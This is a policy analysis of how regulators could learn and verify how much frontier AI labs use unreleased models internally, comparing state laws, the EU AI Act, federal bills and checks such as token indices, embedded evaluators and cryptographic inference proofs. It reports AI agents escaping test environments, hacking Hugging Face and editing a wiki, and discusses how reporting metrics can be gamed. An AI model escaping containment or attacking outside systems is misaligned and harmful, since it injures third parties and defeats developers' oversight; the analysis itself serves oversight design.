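Officials also have few sources of information about the model besides the lab until it goes on sale, when customers, researchers and journalists can report on it. Both state laws require summaries, not the underlying data. New York's register would show that the lab exists but not that it has a new model. In March, California's transparency report would give the release date but not when staff started using the model. The EU report would describe the internal use only after it had happened, and there would be no report if the lab never released the model.

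### Why the triggers depend on what labs know

If a reporting duty starts at public release, the lab controls when it starts. A lab that gains more from using a model than from selling it can put off the release. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. Under a release-based rule, OpenAI wouldn't have had to tell officials about that model before the attack.

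A duty triggered by risk applies regardless of release date, but the lab usually has to find the risk first. Under the EU Code, a lab must reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. Whether growing usage weakens that argument depends on facts outsiders lack: how many agents are running, how many are monitored and how much they speed up research. For example, an official who had read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have had little reason to ask questions.

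Incident reports have a similar weakness. New York counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' edits to a German wiki, which OpenAI acknowledged only months after they began, probably meet none of these conditions.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need facts about a lab to show that a law covers it, but can't demand those facts until they have shown that it does. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from developers, but the department would have to know which developers to ask. Its ban on deployment without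 compliance applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A lab could break the law with an internal model for years unless an employee reported it. SB 53 protects some employees who report such violations, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

### OpenAI's proposal for federal rules

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint from June 2026, addresses part of this problem. OpenAI accepts that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments how capabilities develop over time, and it proposes periodic assessments by independent organisations. These would cover progress towards recursive self-improvement and highly capable internal deployments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would certify the assessors and develop the measurements. Labs would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI and publish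 an account of how they track progress, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the measurements should include a usage total. This could be a serious omission, because a lab might satisfy the requirement with benchmark scores alone.

The June blueprint was narrower than the state laws in one respect, because it proposed incident reports for "deployed models", while California and New York ask whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, so if "deployed" meant released to customers, labs could have been free not to report incidents with unreleased models.

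OpenAI's position had changed by September, after the Hugging Face attack. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports requiring labs to notify organisations whose systems their models break into during development or evaluation. Lehane also asks for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and urges Congress to act before it adjourns. Congress had not yet enacted a federal framework and was due to adjourn in December, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

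*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, objects that the certified assessors and the metrics for recursive self-improvement don't exist yet. CAISI would have to develop the metrics with the companies it was measuring. The commentary also warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal system was ready to replace them. For internal usage, that would mean losing even the quarterly summaries for a while.

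This criticism applies less to usage than to self-improvement. There is no agreed way to measure how close a lab is to recursive self-improvement, but labs already count tokens and running time. A law could require those counts now, while CAISI works on the harder measurements.

### The federal bills

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the core elements of the state laws are influencing a possible federal bill. A bill that copied their provisions on internal use would also not require labs to report how much they use their own models.

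Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For an unreleased model, the lab would hold most of the evidence of such a risk.

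The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Until the new wording is out, it is hard to tell whether labs would still have to submit the quarterly summaries.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because the law exempts research, The Next Web reported that month.

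Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or a system into service. However, Article 3(11) counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service. The labs can reasonably argue that the exemption covers the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills at the time. But Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. OpenAI can reply that it never meant the agents to leave the test environment.

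The exemption is harder to defend for everyday use. An engineer who relies on an unreleased model to maintain a lab's servers is using it for ordinary work, even if the lab also learns something about the model. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who worry that companies could avoid the Act by organising such work as research and development.

The Commission's decision on this may matter more for the disclosure of usage than anything it discovers about the hacks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information and access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the exemption ends once staff rely on a model, the Commission could ask for an exact token count. If it lasts until release, the Commission would have a weak basis for asking about the 1.3 trillion tokens in the example. In either case, the public might not see the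 number.

### The case against broader duties

Labs create many experimental model versions, and some may exist for only a day. Having to assess each one could burden ordinary research and discourage useful experiments, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge. This is a good argument against requiring a separate risk assessment for every version, but a weak one against requiring a quarterly total from logs that labs already keep. Few companies would have to report. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face its strictest obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. New York's reporting duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

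A law could replace "extensively" with a threshold for cumulative inference compute, an option that Kwon and Casper discuss. Officials could check compute more easily than a lab's description of its own work, but compute may not track risk well. A lab could exceed the threshold by having a weak model sort documents, while another stayed under it with a few powerful agents that could change its training code. Labs could also stay under the threshold by splitting a model into several variants, unless the law counted them together.

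Leaks are a more serious concern, at least for detailed reports, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Narayan proposes that states share the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states without their own reporting law, but a single break-in could expose reports from several labs. Other industries manage similar risks. US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial results before their products go on sale.

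Officials may be unable to verify what labs send them. Neither state law sets up an independent check, and New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state's attorney general then announced a unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

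Both states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A usage total might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. A wrong figure in an official report could therefore go unpunished and mislead people who assumed that someone had checked it. But the current summaries have the same problem and are harder to check. An official can compare a token count with last quarter's count or with the lab's computing capacity, but has few ways to check a sentence saying that the risk remains low.

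## How could the figures be checked without exposing trade secrets?

Officials who receive a usage figure need a way to check it, and labs want assurance that the check won't reveal how they train their models. No existing proposal on its own would produce a verified total of internal usage. The table compares the main options.

| Method | What it measures | Whom outsiders must trust | What could leak | How a lab could game it |
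|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of compute | Share that goes to internal inference | The lab | Research strategy | Count agents' work as experiments |
| Capital share of research spending | Compute as a share of research costs | The lab and its accountants | Rough structure of its spending | Move costs between departments |
| Time tracking | How researchers spend their hours | The lab | Priorities, staff privacy | Use vague categories |
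| Public index of tokens | Growth in usage | The lab | Arrival of new models | Change what it counts |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Whatever the records show | The evaluators | Methods, if an evaluator talks | Withhold records or pick a lenient evaluator |
| Cloud providers' reports | Total chips rented | The provider | Total capacity | Move work to its own data centres |
| Cryptographic proofs | Which model produced an output | The proof software | Prompts and replies | Leave some work undeclared |

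### Compute, spending and researchers' time

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating its own development. The most relevant to usage are the distribution of compute, the capital share of spending and how researchers use their time.

The **distribution of compute** comes closest to measuring internal usage directly. A lab would report how much compute it used for each stage of training, for evaluations, for experiments, for internal inference and for serving customers. If internal inference grows faster than customer inference, AI is probably doing more of the lab's work. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger.

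Labs probably track their compute closely already, so the main difficulty is sorting it by use. Chan and colleagues suggest one program that tags jobs as they reach the chips and another that classifies agents' logs. Labs could still classify the same work differently. When an agent starts an experiment, one lab might count only the agent's tokens as internal inference, while another might include the whole experiment. Chan and colleagues also rate these figures as highly sensitive, because they reveal a lab's resources and how productively it uses them.

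The **capital share** is easier to produce and less sensitive:

capital share = 100 × compute costs for research and development ÷ all research and development costs

Labs already keep these accounts for budgets and taxes, but the capital share calculated from them is a poor guide to how much a lab uses its own models. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on salaries and other research costs, which makes its capital share 80%. If it buys another $700 million of computing for its agents, the share rises to 81.3%. Spending that $700 million on a training run would raise it by the same amount. If the lab instead moves chips from experiments to agents, the share doesn't change.

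To measure **researchers' time**, software would record what is on each researcher's screen, and an AI system would sort it into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. The lab would then report the mean and median share of time for each activity. Hours don't convert into tokens, since a person can direct four agents or forty in the same afternoon. The data would still help forecasters, because Kwa's two scenarios for how far extra code can speed up research differ in the share of time spent coding. Chan and colleagues rate the data's sensitivity as low to moderate, though employees may object to the monitoring. The software would also miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk.

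One recommendation is that governments collect the compute and spending figures confidentially and possibly publish only industry totals. A total gives limited protection because there are so few frontier labs. If three labs use 20, 50 and 130 billion tokens a day, the published total is 200 billion. The largest lab can subtract its own figure and learn that its two rivals use 70 billion between them.

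Labs may also understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the figures or collect some of the data themselves using a standard procedure.

### Fifteen questions, one of them about the amount of inference

Charnock and colleagues drew up a table of fifteen example disclosures in four groups, condensed here.

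| Group | What a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on a few benchmarks; the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models |
| Usage | The kinds of tasks; how long models work without human steering, from seconds to days; the share of training pipeline changes that a human expert reviews, and how |
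| Safety mitigations | The safeguards; how the lab has stress-tested them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor the models |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; worrying behaviours the lab watches for and its planned responses; how it updates its practices; roughly how many employees have access |

Of the figures here, only the share of internal inference measures how much models are used. A lab could calculate it in operations, chip-hours or tokens, averaged over the month before publication. But the share depends on which uses the lab counts. The lab in the earlier example, with 100 billion internal tokens a day, could report 20% if it counted only the unreleased model, 70% if it counted all research use, or 100% if it also counted office work done on a model that researchers use. All three answers are defensible, so a regulator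 would have to specify which uses to count.

Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to limit leaks. A lab could publish ratios or other normalised figures instead of raw compute. It could tell auditors and regulators about a new model family at once and the public after a short delay. It could describe its uses in general terms, such as "coding assistance". If it can't summarise some figures safely, such as chip-hours, it could share them only with regulators or with third parties who have signed confidentiality agreements.

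For anyone trying to measure usage, delayed publication seems less harmful than a general description or a private report. A three-month-old figure may be far below current usage, but it still adds an accurate point to the historical record. A general description omits the number, and a private report gives it only to the recipient.

Charnock and colleagues would rather labs write a separate report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, than add a section to the document that accompanies each new model. Reports tied to releases could omit internal work that didn't contribute to a particular model. They accept that outsiders would find the contents hard to verify, but think labs have little incentive to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later. This deterrent only works if contrary evidence eventually comes out, which might never happen for a token count.

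### A quarterly index of internal tokens

A lab could publish normalised figures as an index. Suppose it sets its average daily internal tokens in the first quarter of 2026 to 100 and publishes every later quarter relative to that, without disclosing the token counts. The last two columns show what it would publish if it changed its definition in the fourth quarter.

| Quarter | Tokens per day (private) | Index, same definition | Index, adding training attempts in Q4 | Index, moving some agents to "training" in Q4 |
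|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q2 | 20 billion | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Q3 | 50 billion | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Q4 | 90 billion | 900 | 1,500 | 500 |

If the definition of usage stays constant, a forecaster can learn from the index that usage grew ninefold in three quarters, and that growth slowed from 2.5-fold in the third quarter to 1.8-fold in the fourth. The index doesn't show whether this lab uses its own models more than another lab whose index is 300.

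A regulator who sees only the index can still spot changes worth asking about. A jump from 200 to 500, for example, might mean that staff have a new model. If the lab also discloses in confidence that the base is 10 billion tokens, the regulator can convert every later value into tokens.

A rival sees the same growth and might guess that a strong model arrived in the third quarter, though it may already know that by publication. The larger danger for the lab is that one absolute figure reveals the whole series. If an executive mentions in an interview that staff used 50 billion tokens a day over the summer, a rival can work out that 100 stands for 10 billion tokens a day. It then knows the lab's usage in every past or future quarter the lab publishes.

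Changing the definition can distort the index in either direction. In the fourth quarter, the lab might start counting the 60 billion tokens a day that models generate while attempting tasks during training. The index would reach 1,500, and usage would seem to have tripled in a quarter. Or the lab might reclassify 40 billion tokens of agents' work on training runs as "training". The index would stay at 500, and growth would seem to have stopped. A lab could have honest reasons for either change. Even if the definition stayed the same, a new model that splits the same text into 30% more tokens would raise the index by 30%.

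Statistical offices have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they handle it by calculating one period both ways. Suppose the lab's third-quarter usage was 80 billion tokens a day with training attempts included. This broader count then grew 1.875-fold to 150 billion, so the linked index for the fourth quarter would be 938. That growth rate is correct for the broader definition, but the index no longer converts into tokens. A regulator who multiplied it by the original base would get 94 billion, which isn't the lab's usage by either definition.

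Readers could account for a change that the lab announced, but someone would have to look at the logs to catch an unannounced one.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, speak to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents evaluators' access as the alternative to publication. Evaluators would therefore be well placed to check usage figures.

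Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a claim a lab has made, try to verify or falsify it, and report the result publicly. The proposal concerns claims about whether models might covertly subvert their developers, but an evaluator could check Anthropic's 12% figure for AI-driven work the same way. The evaluator would recalculate the share from the allocation records and publish something like "correct to within two percentage points", from which a rival would learn almost nothing new.

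METR, which already publishes conclusions from evidence it can't show, could give usage as a range, such as "between 50 and 150 billion tokens a day." A range would be far more informative than an index and would still hide the exact count.

Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators, and the arrangements to make them trustworthy are unfinished. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm that supplies some of its evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report findings.

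Publication is another weak point, because Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings under the October arrangement with METR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a usage total counts as sensitive, METR could confirm it but be unable to publish it. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test of usage would need a written counting procedure, so that a second evaluator could get the same total from the same logs.

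A lab that chooses its own evaluator can also choose a lenient one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this "evaluator shopping". Assigning evaluators would probably do more to make usage figures credible than giving them deeper access, because a lenient evaluator with full access could still accept a definition of usage that suits the lab.

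### What cloud providers could report

A cloud provider could tell a regulator how many chips a lab rents without learning any new secrets itself. But the total, like the provider's bills, wouldn't show what the lab used the chips for.

Suppose a lab rents a million chips from a cloud provider for a quarter. It tells a regulator that it used 50% of the capacity to serve customers, 40% for training and experiments, and 10% for internal inference. The provider can confirm the million chips but not the 10%, because its records would look the same if the lab had reported half of its internal inference as experiments.

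A provider might be able to recognise some kinds of work from patterns of activity. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while customers' demand rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because it mixes training with inference. Requests from the lab's engineers and from customers can also run on the same chips at the same time, and only the lab's account records show who sent which.

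Coverage would be incomplete too. Google owns its data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Anthropic rents chips from several companies, including Google, and a regulator would have to add their reports together. A lab could also avoid scrutiny by moving internal work into its own data centres. The total would still be a useful check on the other figures from a lab that rents nearly all its computing power. If the lab's token index rose tenfold while the number of chips it rented only doubled, it would have to explain the difference, perhaps by pointing to smaller models, more efficient software or fewer experiments.

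### Proof of which model produced an output

FlashProve is a prototype from Anthropic and outside cryptographers that proves which language model generated a given reply. The lab first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the lab to one exact set of model weights without revealing them. For each reply, the lab then produces a proof that those weights generated the text. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

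Proofs of this kind used to be far too slow. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing work from 2024. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and found an overhead of about 72 times per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load. One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

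At that speed, one H100 could prove about 9.5 million tokens a day. A lab that used 100 billion tokens a day on such a model could generate them with about 150 H100s but would need about 10,500 to prove them all. The proofs would fill 1.8 petabytes a day. If the lab proved a random thousandth of its requests instead, it would need about 11 H100s, and one 24-thread computer could just about keep up with checking the proofs. These figures assume short requests and a model with 17 billion parameters active per token. Internal agents often send much longer requests, probably to much larger models.

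Each day, the lab could commit to a complete log of its internal requests, and a regulator could then pick entries at random and ask the lab to prove that it ran them. If the lab had invented 1% of the log, a sample of a few thousand entries would almost certainly expose it. The lab could still inflate its usage by running pointless prompts, because it could prove that it ran those too.

The more serious problem is that labs could understate their usage, and proofs don't prevent this. If a lab runs ten million requests but logs only one million, it can prove every entry in the log, and a checker can't tell that the other nine million are missing. FlashProve therefore shows which model did the work a lab declares, but not how much work the lab did in total.

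The checks could also expose the secrets they are meant to protect. A customer who checks a proof already has the prompt and the reply, but for internal work these may contain the lab's research ideas, so a regulator might need to check the proofs on a computer inside the lab. Outsiders would also have to trust the software. Its designers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. They also haven't formally verified the program that generates the proofs. If that program were faulty, a sound checker would reject any false proof it produced, but the program might still leak information about the weights.

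In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) discusses schemes that would use proofs or repeated calculations to show that monitored chips run only permitted models, and notes that these schemes also need measures to account for undeclared computation. For internal usage, that would mean accounting for every chip, and cloud providers' totals or evaluators' inspections could help. Even a complete account of the chips wouldn't separate staff from customers when both use the same model, so someone would still have to examine the lab's account records.
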